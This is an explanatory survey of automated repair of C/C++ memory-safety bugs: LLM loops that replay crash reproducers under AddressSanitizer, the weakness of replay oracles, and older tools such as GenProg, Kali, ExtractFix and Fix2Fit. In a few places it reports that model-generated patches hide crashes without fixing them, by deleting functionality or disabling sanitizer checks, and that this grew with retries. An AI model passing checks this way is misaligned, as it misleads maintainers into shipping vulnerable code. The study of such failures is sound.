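# Language-model repair loops driven by crash reproducers and sanitizer reports

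## How crash replay and sanitizer reports steer a repair loop

Automated vulnerability repair uses software to write code changes that remove security flaws from programs. In its current form for C and C++ programs, a large language model receives the source code, an input that crashes the program, and a printed diagnosis of the memory error behind the crash. The model edits the code, then a script rebuilds the program and runs the crashing input again. This repair loop continues until the crash stops. The crashing input is called the reproducer, though security papers also call it a proof of concept (PoC) or a proof of vulnerability (PoV).

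Many reproducers come from fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of random or mutated inputs until one makes it fail. Google's OSS-Fuzz does this for open-source projects. The ARVO dataset holds over 5,000 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz found, each with its reproducer and the developers' fix. Meta used ARVO to build its repair benchmark, AutoPatchBench.

### The sanitizer and its report

A C program can write past the end of a buffer and keep running with corrupted data, failing much later or never. A sanitizer is a set of checks that the compiler inserts into the program to stop it when a memory error or other undefined behaviour occurs and print a report. AddressSanitizer, the most important one here, detects out-of-bounds accesses to heap, stack and global objects, uses of freed memory, double frees and some leaks. According to LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* manual, the checks typically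 make a program run at half its normal speed.

The mechanism comes from *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012). The tool reserves one-eighth of the address space as "shadow memory", where each byte describes eight bytes of the program's memory. Zero means that the program may access all eight, a number *k* from 1 to 7 means only the first *k*, and a negative value means none. Before each read or write, the inserted code checks the shadow byte at (address >> 3) + offset and aborts if it forbids the access. A replacement allocator puts forbidden strips, called redzones, around every heap block. When the program frees a block, the allocator marks all of it as forbidden and delays its reuse. It also stores the call stack for each allocation and free, to be printed in the report.

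LLVM's manual gives the report for a tiny program that allocates an array of 100 integers, frees it, and then returns one of its elements. Shortened, it has these parts:

| Part | In the example | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Error type | `heap-use-after-free` | The program touched heap memory that it had already freed. |
| Access size | `READ of size 4` | It tried to read four bytes, the size of one integer. |
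| Crash stack | `#0 … in main`, line 4 | The function calls active at the error, innermost first. Line 4 is the `return`. |
| Position | `4 bytes inside of 400-byte region` | The second element of the array. |
| Free stack | `freed by thread T0 here`, `main`, line 4 | Where the program released the block. (The `delete` is actually on line 3; the printout is one line off.) |
| Allocation stack | `previously allocated by thread T0 here`, `main`, line 2 | Where the program obtained the block. |

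The UNSW COMP2521 course page *heap buffer overflow* points out that, on a line such as `dest[i] = src[i]`, the word READ or WRITE in a sanitizer report shows the programmer which of the two arrays to suspect.

An overflow report usually has no free stack, so the line giving the bad address's position relative to the allocated memory matters more for diagnosis. In an example from Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024), a loop reads five elements of a four-byte buffer, and the report places the bad address "0 bytes after 4-byte region". The crash stack points to the loop, and the allocation stack points to the line in `main` that created the buffer. Either the loop runs one step too far or the buffer is one byte too short. The report doesn't show which, because that depends on what the program is meant to do.

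An AddressSanitizer report marks the first violation the tool detected, but the underlying mistake may have happened much earlier, in a function that has since returned. Meta found that the responsible code was often missing from the crash stack. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which roughly 60% of fixes changed a function on the crash stack, so it is reasonable to start with the stack but also necessary to look beyond it. A crash-site guard is a check added where the program crashes, and a root-cause fix is a change made where the program first goes wrong, though one line can sometimes be both.

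### One round of the loop

Systems differ a good deal in what the model is allowed to do, but each repair round follows a standard pattern. Meta's reference patch generator is a simple example.

1. **Localise.** The system chooses the code to work on. Meta's generator takes the source locations in the crash stack and extracts every function that contains one. An agent, meaning a model with tools for searching files and running commands, can look further afield.
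2. **Edit.** The model proposes a change. Meta's prompt tells it to assume that the root cause lies in one of the extracted functions and to rewrite that function in full.
3. **Compile with the sanitizer.** If the build fails, the round ends here.
4. **Replay the reproducer.** If the sanitizer reports an error again, the patch fails.
5. **Run the regression tests**, that is, the project's tests as they stood before the fix. Meta's generator leaves this step out.
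6. **Return the failure text.** The compiler message, the new sanitizer report or the failed test goes back to the model, and another round begins.

The loop stops at the first patch that passes, or when the budget runs out. Meta allowed five steps per attempt and up to ten retries. Each retry clears the model's context so that the model doesn't stay stuck on a bad idea. Wang and colleagues describe current repair agents similarly, with a validation step that replays the crash and runs the developers' test suite.

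The oracle, the automatic test that decides whether a patch succeeds, can check very little. In *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a patch succeeds if it compiles and the sanitizer no longer reports the vulnerability on the original reproducer. The survey *SoK* (2025) calls this kind of validation a "triggering test" and traces it through many older tools. Often the model has access to the same reproducer throughout the repair. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "oracle-reuse problem", in which the same evidence is used first to guide the patch and then to judge it.

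Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, run each reproducer ten times because some flaws, such as race conditions, crash the program only on some runs. Their script also separates a crash caused by the vulnerability from an ordinary error exit, since a program may correctly reject a malformed file. Iranmanesh and colleagues record one of three outcomes: reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. They include the third because a timeout or a missing test driver also produces no crash, so a script that checked only for crashes would log a broken setup as a successful repair.

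### Passing patches and correct patches

Let *P* be the set of patches that pass the oracle, and let *C* be the set of correct patches, which remove the flaw for all inputs and keep the program's intended behaviour. The members of *P* are plausible patches, which Long and Rinard (2016) define in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* as patches that pass every test in the suite used to validate them. A plausible patch outside *C* is called an overfitting patch because it fits only the tests used to validate it.

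A toy function in Meta's announcement shows how much the two sets can differ. It copies a string into an eight-character buffer without checking the length, and the reproducer is a long row of the letter A. Meta's suggested patch passes by copying at most seven characters and adding a terminator. A patch would also pass if it returned early whenever the input begins with six As, enlarged the buffer until this particular string fits, or deleted the copy. The first two would still overflow on other strings, and the last would remove the function's purpose. Meta's patch belongs to *C* only if the rest of the program can handle silently truncated text, and crash tests don't check that.

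A correct patch will normally pass the replay, so *C* lies inside *P*. One exception arises because AddressSanitizer exits at the first error it detects, so a second, unrelated bug may keep the same reproducer crashing after the first is fixed. Wang and colleagues call replay oracles "complete but not sound" because they accept correct patches but also accept some incorrect ones. Richer tests can also reject correct patches. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a test can depend on the exact message or interface of one particular fix. A valid alternative then fails, and part of *C* falls outside *P*. Valid alternatives are common enough for this to matter. In one study they cite, 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed syntactically from the developers' patches.

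Now consider the stopping rule. The loop returns the first candidate in *P*. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the model draws every candidate independently from a fixed distribution *D*, where *D*(*X*) is the chance that a draw lands in the set *X*. The chance that a returned patch is correct is then

*D*(*C* ∩ *P*) / *D*(*P*).

Because the number of rounds does not appear in this expression, extra rounds do not change the odds that a returned patch is correct. They do raise the chance that the loop returns some patch, from *D*(*P*) for one round to 1 − (1 − *D*(*P*))ⁿ for *n* rounds.

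Real loops break the independence assumption because the model writes each new patch after seeing the failure text from the last one. That text gives information about membership in *P*, namely that the program still crashes and at which line. It helps with *C* only to the extent that understanding the crash leads the model to the flaw. It may even hurt, since Meta observed that patches which hide the crash without fixing its cause became more frequent when the model retried within the same attempt.

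So nothing in the stopping rule favours *C*. If the loop ends there, the reason is the model's habits, the prompt or a stronger oracle. How strongly these favour *C* has to be measured and can't be inferred from the size of *P* alone, because a competent model does not pick patches at random. Older search-based tools came closer to random selection. Long and Rinard counted the patches that two such tools could generate for 69 defects in eight open-source programs, and typically found hundreds to a thousand times as many plausible patches as correct ones. For PHP the ratio was only in the tens. They attributed the difference to PHP's test suite, which had ten times as many tests as any of the others, since a better oracle shrinks *P*. They also found that widening the search often led the tools to fewer correct repairs, partly because a wrong patch that passed validation first blocked the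 correct one.

### What a silent replay shows

If the reproducer runs without triggering a sanitizer report, that shows only that the inserted checks detected no error in this build, on this input, during that run.

AddressSanitizer can miss memory errors. Serebryany and colleagues give the example of a write to position 500 of a 100-byte array, which can land beyond the redzone in a neighbouring block that the program is allowed to use, so AddressSanitizer reports nothing. A use of freed memory can also go unreported if the program has allocated and freed enough memory in between for the block to become available for reuse. Trail of Bits adds that there are no redzones between the fields of a structure, and that memory from a custom allocator escapes the checks unless the allocator marks it. A patch that only moves a bad access, or changes what lies next to it, could therefore turn a reported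 error into an unreported one. A patch can also remove the report without fixing the flaw by adding Clang's `no_sanitize("address")` attribute, which switches off the checks for a chosen function.

An AddressSanitizer report is firm evidence of an error, because the tool gives essentially no false alarms except in some container checks and in programs only partly built with it. A run that produces no report is much weaker evidence that the error is gone.

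The replay also tests only one input, so a patch that passes it can still fail on others. It may fail on a variant input, a different input that triggers the same flaw. Researchers usually find variant inputs by fuzzing. The patch may also mishandle a benign input, one that the correctly fixed program handles without error.

Iranmanesh and colleagues give an example of the first kind from plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could write files outside its target directory, and the project's 2016 fix refused any entry whose path did not begin with that directory's path. The check compared the paths character by character, so a neighbouring directory called `target_EVIL` passed the check for `target`. The maintainers closed the gap more than nine years later. No sanitizer was involved, but the fix failed in the same way as an overfitting patch for a crash,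 and experienced humans wrote it. This matters for grading because evaluators often measure a patch against a reference patch that they take as correct, usually the maintainers' own.

The second kind appears in a PHP bug that Le and colleagues describe, in which the call `range(9.9, [])` crashed the interpreter. A guard that raises an error just before the unsafe access stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. The developers added a test for that call along with their fix, and the guarded version fails it. A test that a project's developers add with their own fix is called a maintainer test; papers also use "developer's test" or "PoC+ test".

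Le and colleagues grade patches in four stages, each of which addresses a different question.

| Stage | Question | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Does the patched code still compile and link? | How the program behaves |
| Reproducer | Does the known crashing input still crash it? | Variant inputs, and any function lost along the way |
| Regression tests | Do the project's older tests still pass? | Behaviour that no older test covers |
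| Maintainer test | Does the program behave as its developers intended on inputs close to the bug? | Inputs beyond the chosen ones, and valid fixes of a different design that fail |

A patch is "plausible" relative to a particular oracle, and papers choose different ones. *ExploreRepair* (2026) calls a patch plausible once it passes the reproducer test, and defines the "overfitting rate" as the share of all evaluated vulnerabilities whose patch passes that test but fails the unit tests. The false discovery rate is the share of patches accepted by a weaker oracle that a stronger one rejects. If a system attempts 200 vulnerabilities, 100 of its patches pass the replay, and 40 of those fail the stronger test, the overfitting rate is 20% and the false discovery rate is 40%. The false discovery rate is the relevant number for someone about to merge a patch that has just passed.

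## Test-driven repair, 2009–2017: patches that passed and were wrong

Before language models, a typical repair tool took a program and its test suite, including at least one test that failed because of the bug, and searched for an edit that made every test pass. GenProg, a 2009 tool for C programs, is the best known. In 2015, researchers re-examined its published patches and found that almost all were wrong.

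### How GenProg searches

GenProg uses genetic programming, a search method that scores a population of candidate programs and breeds the next generation from the better ones. Each candidate is a list of edits to the buggy program. An edit deletes a statement, replaces it, or inserts another in front of it. GenProg copies every statement it adds from elsewhere in the same program, on the assumption that a programmer who made a mistake in one place probably did the same thing correctly in another.

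*ARJA* (Yuan and Banzhaf, 2017) describes how GenProg works. GenProg runs all the tests and weights each statement by how suspicious it looks. It then makes *N* copies of an empty edit list and adds random edits to each, favouring the suspicious statements. Each list is a candidate patch, and its fitness depends on how many tests it passes. In each generation, GenProg selects *N*/2 parents by fitness, cuts the lists of two parents at random points and swaps the tails to make offspring. It then mutates the parents and offspring, which together form the next population. The search ends when a candidate passes every test or the budget runs out.

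Two later tools changed the search but kept the stopping rule. RSRepair replaced the genetic search with random search and made only one edit per patch. AE tried candidates in a fixed order and skipped those it recognised as equivalent to earlier ones.

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported fixing 55 of 105 defects in real C programs, at $8 each. RSRepair's developers tried 24 of those 55 defects and reported fixing all of them. AE's developers reported fixing 54 of the same 105.

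### The re-examination of 2015

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) downloaded the published patches, rebuilt the programs and compared their output with the correct output for each test. Most of the patches, including 304 of GenProg's 414, gave a wrong result on at least one input in the test suite meant to validate them.

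The validation scripts were at fault. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which conventionally signals success, and not whether the image was correct. A patch could therefore pass even if the patched program produced the wrong image or none, and 137 of GenProg's 155 libtiff patches were implausible.

PHP's developers wrote their test-running script in PHP, and GenProg's harness ran that script on the patched interpreter, so a bad patch could break the test runner along with the program under test. The harness checked only the upper eight bits of the returned status, which are zero both when the script succeeds and when it crashes with a segmentation fault. A patch that crashed PHP could therefore pass. Of the 196 PHP patches, only 29 were plausible, and the number of PHP defects with a plausible patch fell from 28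 to 5.

Qi and colleagues call such checks "weak proxies", meaning that they accept a patch based on some property weaker than correct output. They fixed the scripts and then judged every plausible patch by hand, except that for RSRepair they judged only the first five patches for each defect.

| System | Defects tried | Reported fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to a single deletion |
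|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | 105 | n/a | 27 | 3 | All, by design |

So the scripts explain only part of the collapse. Of the 110 GenProg patches that did pass their tests, 105 were still wrong. Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed the fault in every patch they rejected. They also found that 36 of the benchmark's 105 supposed defects were deliberate changes in functionality rather than bugs.

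The last column of the table counts patches that amount to removing one statement or block, or to inserting one `return` or `exit`. The code often looked more complicated but had the same effect. Deletion passed the tests because the failing test was often the only one that used a particular feature, so once the feature was gone, no test in the suite could fail.

Some of these deletions were dangerous. One libtiff defect was an integer-overflow check that fired when it shouldn't. No test covered the cases where the check should fire, so the generated patches removed it and reopened an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code. Patches for a BASIC compiler likewise removed an overcautious check and allowed a buffer overflow. A gzip patch left the program unable to decompress non-empty files. In Wireshark and PHP, generated patches eliminated memory-management errors by stopping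 the programs from freeing the memory, which usually causes a leak. Qi and colleagues remark that human developers sometimes do the same when they can't fix a memory bug.

They then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, by forcing an `if` condition to true or false, inserting a `return`, or deleting a statement. Kali works through the 500 most suspicious statements in a fixed order and usually finds a passing patch in tens of minutes. There were fewer than 1,700 candidates for each defect it patched. Kali matched or beat the other three systems on both plausible and correct patches, as the table shows. They did not recommend it as a repair tool, but they thought its patches were useful for diagnosis, since the code Kali deleted was often the code that the program's developers later changed.

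Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the known bad patches, and reran GenProg on every case where it had gone wrong. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them incorrect. After they added two more tests to catch those, it produced no patches.

They offer two explanations. One is that GenProg's search space held few correct patches. A rival tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's. The other is that the fitness score gave the search almost no direction. With one failing test, the unpatched program already passes all the other tests, and a finished repair scores just one test higher. No score in between can reward partial progress, so the genetic search becomes close to a random one. A crash replay has the same problem,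 because the program either crashes or doesn't, although a reader can learn more from a changed sanitizer report than from a test count.

### Tests that the tool never saw

Qi and colleagues judged patches by reading them and writing tests against them. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, published the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues used a method from machine learning. They gave the repair tool one test suite and graded its patches on another. They needed programs with two thorough, independent suites, and found them in a beginners' C course at UC Davis. The students' submissions yielded 998 buggy versions of six small programs. The instructor had written one suite from the assignment text. The researchers generated the other by running KLEE on the model solutions. KLEE analyses a program's possible paths and produces inputs to cover them.

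Given the instructor's tests, GenProg found a passing patch for 466 of 778 buggy programs and RSRepair for 444. The median patch from either tool passed only 75% of the held-out tests. On programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were at least as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one. This is a bad sign for mature software, where nearly everything works before the repair.

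In one of their examples, a student's function should return the median of three numbers, but it returns nothing when the third number is the median and the first is larger than the second. Among the six KLEE tests, only (2, 0, 1) triggers the bug. GenProg's patch adds a rule near the top of the function that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. This gives the right answer, 1, for (2, 0, 1), but none of the other five tests has a second number smaller than the first, so they don't constrain the new rule. The patched function returns 8 for (6, 2, 8) and 2 for (8, 6, 2), where the student's version correctly returned 6. On the instructor's suite, the patch reduces the number of tests passed from six out of seven to five.

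Larger samples of the test suite gave better patches, but the source of the tests mattered even more. Patches the tools built against KLEE's tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built against the instructor's tests did on KLEE's, even though KLEE's suite covered every branch of the model solution. Evidently, a test suite can cover every branch without capturing what the code should do.

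Trimming a GenProg patch to its smallest passing form did not reduce overfitting, and neither did running several GenProg patches side by side and taking a majority vote on the output. The students' own fixes also overfitted. They did slightly better than the tools' patches on the held-out tests, but the difference was not statistically significant. The instructor's versions of the programs were only 13 to 24 lines long, and the students were novices, so the results may not transfer to large projects.

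### The same result in Java

Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java programs, provided evidence from large projects. Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, ran three tools on 224 of these bugs. Two were jGenProg and jKali, Java versions of GenProg and Kali. The third, Nopol, uses a constraint solver to change an `if` condition or add a guard before a statement. Together the tools found passing patches for 47 bugs. An earlier report on the experiment, Martinez, Durieux and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs*, lists 35 bugs for Nopol, 27 for jGenProg and 22 for jKali, with some overlap. jKali, which can only remove or skip code, therefore satisfied the tests for nearly half of the 47 bugs.

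The team examined all 84 patches by hand. One researcher compared each patch with the developers' fix, and a second reviewed the verdict. They judged 11 patches correct and 61 incorrect, and left 12 undecided because they lacked the specialist knowledge to tell. The correct patches covered 9 bugs. The count of 11 may be slightly too high. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2019) report in *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* that a later check found one of the 11, a Nopol patch, to be wrong.

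Nopol matters in the experiment because it solves for a patch instead of searching at random. It records the value a condition must take for each test to pass, then finds an expression that produces those values. Le, Thung and colleagues later studied constraint-based tools like Nopol on two other benchmarks and found that they also overfit. An expression that satisfies every test can still be wrong if the tests don't fully specify the intended behaviour.

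Researchers disagreed about what caused incorrect patches. Yuan and Banzhaf attribute them mainly to weak test suites. Their tool, ARJA, reuses existing statements as GenProg does, but searches more efficiently and prefers simpler patches. On the same 224 bugs, one version of ARJA found passing patches for 59 bugs and correct ones for at least 18, against 27 and 5 for jGenProg. The better search found more correct repairs with no change to the tests, but it also left up to 41 bugs with a passing patch that nobody had shown to be correct, compared with 22 for jGenProg.

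### First remedies

The most direct response was to forbid suspicious edits. In *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, Tan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016) listed generic edits that a search tool may not make, such as deleting a control statement or adding an early exit. They applied the list to GenProg and another search tool, and reported that the resulting patches removed less functionality. Patch linting for today's agents revives the idea. But deletion is sometimes right. Two of Kali's three correct patches delete an `if` statement, as the developers' patches did, so a blanket ban would have blocked them.

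A second response was to generate more tests. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2017), in *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*, begin by splitting a program's inputs into *I*_bug, where it misbehaves, and *I*_correct, where it behaves properly. A perfect patch changes behaviour on all of *I*_bug and nowhere else. A patch can overfit by changing behaviour on only part of *I*_bug, which leaves some variant inputs failing, by changing behaviour on part of *I*_correct, which breaks benign inputs, or by doing both.

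Generated tests can be wrong because a test needs an expected output as well as an input. A test generator has no specification, so it records the buggy program's output as the expected one. Yu and colleagues give the example of an `add` function that wrongly subtracts when its first argument is 10. The generator produces a good test for the input (5, 5), expecting 10, but its test for (10, 8) expects 2, so a correct repair will fail it. If the repair tool must satisfy every generated test, one such test guarantees a wrong patch.

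Yu and colleagues designed two methods to address this problem. For tools that can list many passing patches, MinImpact generates tests for the files that each patch touches and returns the patch that fails the fewest. It tolerates a few failures because a correct patch should fail any generated test that treats the buggy behavior as correct. For constraint-based tools, UnsatGuided adds the generated tests incrementally. They tried the methods with jGenProg and Nopol on the 224 Defects4J bugs. The extra tests often led to a different patch, but they had little effect on whether it was correct.

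This follows from how the generator obtains its answers. Its tests can reveal damage to *I*_correct, where the old behaviour is correct, but they give no useful information about *I*_bug. MinImpact also only ranks patches the tool has already found, so it cannot help if none of them is correct.

Qi and colleagues saw more promise in information from outside the test suite. They point to Prophet, which learned what successful patches look like from a large database of human fixes and tried the most promising candidates first. Prophet found correct patches for 14 of the 105 GenProg defects, compared with 2 for GenProg.

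ClearView was an early tool that repaired programs in response to attacks. It learns conditions that hold throughout a program's normal runs. When a monitor detects a crash, an illegal jump or an out-of-bounds write, ClearView finds a nearby condition that the bad input violated and patches the running binary to enforce it. A red team attacked Firefox through ten vulnerabilities, and ClearView stopped the attacks on nine, with correct patches for at least four. The patched browser also displayed 57 ordinary web pages that were new to the tool.

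### What carries over to crashes

A crash replay is a weak proxy in the same sense as the libtiff scripts, so deleting code is at least as easy a way to pass as it was for GenProg. A patch can remove the bad access or stop freeing the memory that the program later misuses. Regression tests offer little protection when the only test of the affected feature is the failing one, as was common among the defects above.

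The problem of expected answers is easier for crashes. A sanitizer can detect a failure on a new input without being given the correct output, because a use of freed memory is wrong whatever the program was supposed to print. Extra inputs can therefore expose a patch that covers only part of *I*_bug, and later tools used fuzzing to discard such patches. If a patch stops the crash by removing a feature, however, the sanitizer reports no error, and the evaluator still needs a test that somebody wrote.

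The error rates should not carry over to language models. GenProg, RSRepair and AE could not infer what code was for, even from a function's name or comments, and could build patches only from statements already in the program. For most of the defects they had almost no chance of producing a correct patch, which is why GenProg returned no patches when the tests were stronger. A language model can write a missing bounds check and can often at least partly infer why it is needed. If a better oracle rejects its first patch, a later one may well be correct.

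## Repair from a crash before language models, 2016–2022

A sanitizer enforces general rules, for example that an access must stay inside its object. Suppose a program crashes on `a[i]` because `i` is 12 and the array has 10 elements. The sanitizer has detected one bad value, but the violated rule is `i < 10`. A patch that ensures `i < 10` whenever the program reaches that line prevents the crash for every input, including untested ones.

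Gao, Wang and colleagues call such a condition a crash-free constraint in *Beyond Tests* (2020). Their tool, ExtractFix, derives one from a single crashing run and uses it in place of a test suite. Earlier tools such as Nopol also generated patches by solving constraints, but those constraints required only that the given tests pass.

### How ExtractFix turns a crash into an edit

ExtractFix has six templates, each pairing a kind of crash with the condition that would have prevented it.

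| Crash | Code | Crash-free constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Failed assertion | `assert(C)` | `C` |
| Access outside an object | `*p` | `p ≥ base(p)` and `p + sizeof(*p) ≤ base(p) + size(p)` |
| Integer overflow | `a op b` | The exact result lies between the type's minimum and maximum |
| Overlapping copy | `memcpy(p, q, s)` | `p + s ≤ q` or `q + s ≤ p` |
| Null pointer | `*p` | `p ≠ 0` |
| Division by zero | `a / b` | `b ≠ 0` |

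Here `base(p)` and `size(p)` are the start and length of the object that `p` points into. The sanitizer has them only as numbers from one run, so ExtractFix also records which program variables held those numbers so that it can write the constraint in terms of variables.

A small example program reads a one-byte count `n` from a file and allocates a table for `n` one-byte entries. If the file also specifies an end marker after the last entry, the program calls `close_table`.

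```c
size_t table_size(size_t n) {
    size_t len = n;              // should be n + 1
    return len;
}

char *new_table(size_t n) {
    return malloc(table_size(n));
}

void close_table(char *t, size_t n) {
    t[n] = END;                  // the crash
}
```

With `n` = 4, the sanitizer reports a write just past a four-byte region. The crash stack contains `close_table` and the allocation stack contains `new_table`. The mistake is in `table_size`, which is on neither stack because it returned before the program called `malloc`. ExtractFix's method would handle this crash in four steps.

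1. **Extract the constraint.** The template for out-of-bounds accesses gives `n + 1 ≤ size(t)`. The table came from a call to `malloc` with the value of `len`, so this becomes `n + 1 ≤ len`.
2. **Find places to edit.** Starting at the crash, the tool follows data and control dependencies backwards along the crashing run. It keeps only statements that every path to the crash must pass through, since an edit elsewhere could be bypassed. Both the crash line and `len = n` qualify. ExtractFix ranks the candidates by their distance from the crash, with the nearest first.
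3. **Propagate the constraint backwards.** The tool needs the weakest precondition, meaning the least restrictive condition at the edit that guarantees the constraint at the crash. If the code in between doubled *x* three times and the constraint were *x* < 8, the precondition would be *x* < 1. ExtractFix computes it with KLEE by running the program from the edit to the crash with symbols in place of numbers. For the line `len = n`, it replaces the right-hand side with an unknown function *f*(*n*) and obtains *n* + 1 ≤ *f*(*n*) for every *n*.
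4. **Synthesise the expression.** A solver proposes an *f*, and a second query looks for an input that violates the condition. The original expression, *f*(*n*) = *n*, fails at *n* = 4, so the solver must now satisfy *f*(4) ≥ 5 as well. The cycle repeats until the second query finds no counterexample, as happens with *f*(*n*) = *n* + 1.

The constant 256 would also pass, because `n` is at most 255. ExtractFix therefore searches for expressions that share as much as possible with the original, and among those that pass, it picks the one whose values are closest to the original's.

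The constraint does not determine where the edit should go. A guard at the crash line that skips the write whenever `n` is too large would satisfy it just as well, and the ranking would put that line first. But the guard would leave the table without its end marker, and code that later searches for the marker could read past the end of the table.

Gao, Wang and colleagues work through an example from GNU Coreutils, in which a function fills a buffer by repeatedly copying the filled part, doubling its length each time. When the buffer size is 13, the loop stops one step early and the final `memcpy` copies seven bytes from the start of the buffer to position 6. The source and destination overlap by one byte, which `memcpy` does not allow. ExtractFix changes the loop condition from `i < size / 2` to `i <= size / 2`, as the developers did. Fix2Fit, an earlier tool, produced `i < size / 2 || i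 == 6`, which works for size 13 but fails for size 7. An always-true condition would also satisfy ExtractFix's formula, because the program would never leave the loop to reach the final copy, but the tool's preference for small changes rules it out.

### How often it was right

The evaluation covered 56 vulnerabilities in C programs. ExtractFix extracted a correct constraint for 43 of them and patched all 43, taking under ten minutes on average. The researchers compared the patches with the developers' fixes by hand and judged 28 equivalent. The other 15 either fixed the flaw only partly or changed the program's behaviour in a different way.

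The researchers ran three other tools, including Angelix, on the same 56 vulnerabilities. Angelix solves for a patch using constraints taken from tests. Twenty-six of the vulnerabilities came from an older benchmark with about 2,900 tests per defect. The researchers collected the other 30, which had only a crashing input and a few developer tests.

| Tool | Passing patches, of 56 | Correct, of 26 with many tests | Correct, of 30 with few tests |
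|---|---|---|---|
| ExtractFix | 43 | 12 | 16 |
| Fix2Fit | 33 | 7 | 4 |
| Prophet | 31 | 7 | 2 |
| Angelix | 21 | 5 | 0 |

The last column is the strongest evidence for the method. The other tools did much worse with few tests, but ExtractFix, which needs only the crashing input, did not. The comparison somewhat favours ExtractFix, because the researchers chose vulnerabilities of the types it supports, in programs that KLEE can run, and each of the other tools failed to run on some of the programs. Even so, about a third of ExtractFix's passing patches were incorrect by the researchers' standard, compared with two-thirds or more for the other tools.

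Nazir and Pinzger (2022), in *Presentation*, found in a first manual evaluation that relying on a single crashing run limited ExtractFix. They proposed also using symbolic execution to detect the error and find the places to edit.

### Fuzzing the candidate patches

Fix2Fit, presented in *Crash-Avoiding Program Repair* (Gao, Mechtaev and Roychoudhury, 2019), came out a year before ExtractFix and takes a less demanding approach. It keeps the older method of generating many patches that pass the tests, but it also fuzzes the program during repair and discards any patch that crashes on a new input.

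Their main example is a buffer overflow in FFmpeg, a video library. Before writing some pixels, the decoder checks the room left in the frame and returns an error if `remaining_space < width+3`. The write needs `width+4` bytes, so it goes one byte too far when exactly `width+3` remain. From the one failing input, the tool generated 1,807 plausible patches. One of them changes the check to `remaining_space >= width+3`. This rejects the known bad input but lets the decoder write when less room is left, so an input with `width+2` bytes remaining still causes an overflow.

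An ordinary fuzzer would probably throw that input away. Fuzzers such as AFL keep an input for further mutation if it reaches new code, and this one follows a path that AFL has already seen. Fix2Fit also keeps inputs on which the candidate patches behave differently. It groups patches whose edited expressions have taken the same values on every input so far, and gives each new input *t* a score:

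separability(*t*) = *b*(*t*) / max *b*(*t′*),

where *b*(*t*) is the number of groups that *t* splits and the maximum runs over the inputs generated so far. The fuzzer spends more effort mutating high-scoring inputs. The researchers also tried scoring inputs by how many patches they eliminated. That worked less well on five of the six projects and equally well on the other, probably because a crash often needs one exact value, so an input close to a crashing one may not crash.

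Gao, Mechtaev and Roychoudhury tested Fix2Fit on 81 defects from six OSS-Fuzz projects. In 24 hours it eliminated 28% to 95% of the plausible patches, depending on the project. For FFmpeg it eliminated 61%, compared with 52% when AFL generated the inputs. They also ran the surviving patches on inputs from the other fuzzers, and 96.3% did not crash. They did not report how many patches were correct or formally guarantee that surviving patches were free of crashes. In the ExtractFix comparison, only 11 of Fix2Fit's 33 patches were correct.

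In the FFmpeg example, fuzzing with sanitizers cannot detect that the patch `remaining_space < width+6`, which never causes an overflow, rejects valid images that leave `width+4` or `width+5` bytes. Gao, Mechtaev and Roychoudhury estimated that if a developer supplied the correct result for five to ten of the generated inputs, the tool could eliminate 93% of the candidate patches. Their estimate assumes that each answer rules out all but one of the groups of patches that the input separates.

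### CPR, VulnFix and CrashRepair

Concolic program repair, or CPR (2021), looks for inputs more systematically. Concolic execution runs a program on a concrete input while recording the branch conditions symbolically, then solves for an input that takes a different branch. The survey *Program Repair* (2022) explains that CPR explores the spaces of patches and inputs together. On each new path, it uses a user-supplied constraint to reason about the candidate patches. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (2021) adds that CPR stores candidates as templates with constraints. A template such as `x > a` with a range of permitted values for `a` can represent many patches, and CPR can narrow the range without testing every value.

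Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Program Vulnerability Repair via Inductive Inference*, reran CPR for 30 minutes on each of 39 vulnerabilities from VulnLoc, a benchmark built partly from ExtractFix's. They helped CPR by giving it every variable that the developers' patch used. A correct patch was among CPR's final candidates for 29 vulnerabilities, but CPR ranked it first for only four, and 393rd in one case. For 13 vulnerabilities, the concolic search eliminated no candidates.

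The same paper introduces VulnFix, which infers a condition from examples instead of proving one. Given a place to patch, VulnFix records the values of the program's variables there during crashing and non-crashing runs, then looks for a condition that separates the two sets of values. Few fuzzed inputs reach a given line deep in a large program, so it is hard to get enough varied examples. VulnFix therefore pauses the program at that line, changes the values in memory and resumes it to see whether it crashes. It can also resize a buffer in place by converting part of AddressSanitizer's redzone into usable memory, or the reverse.

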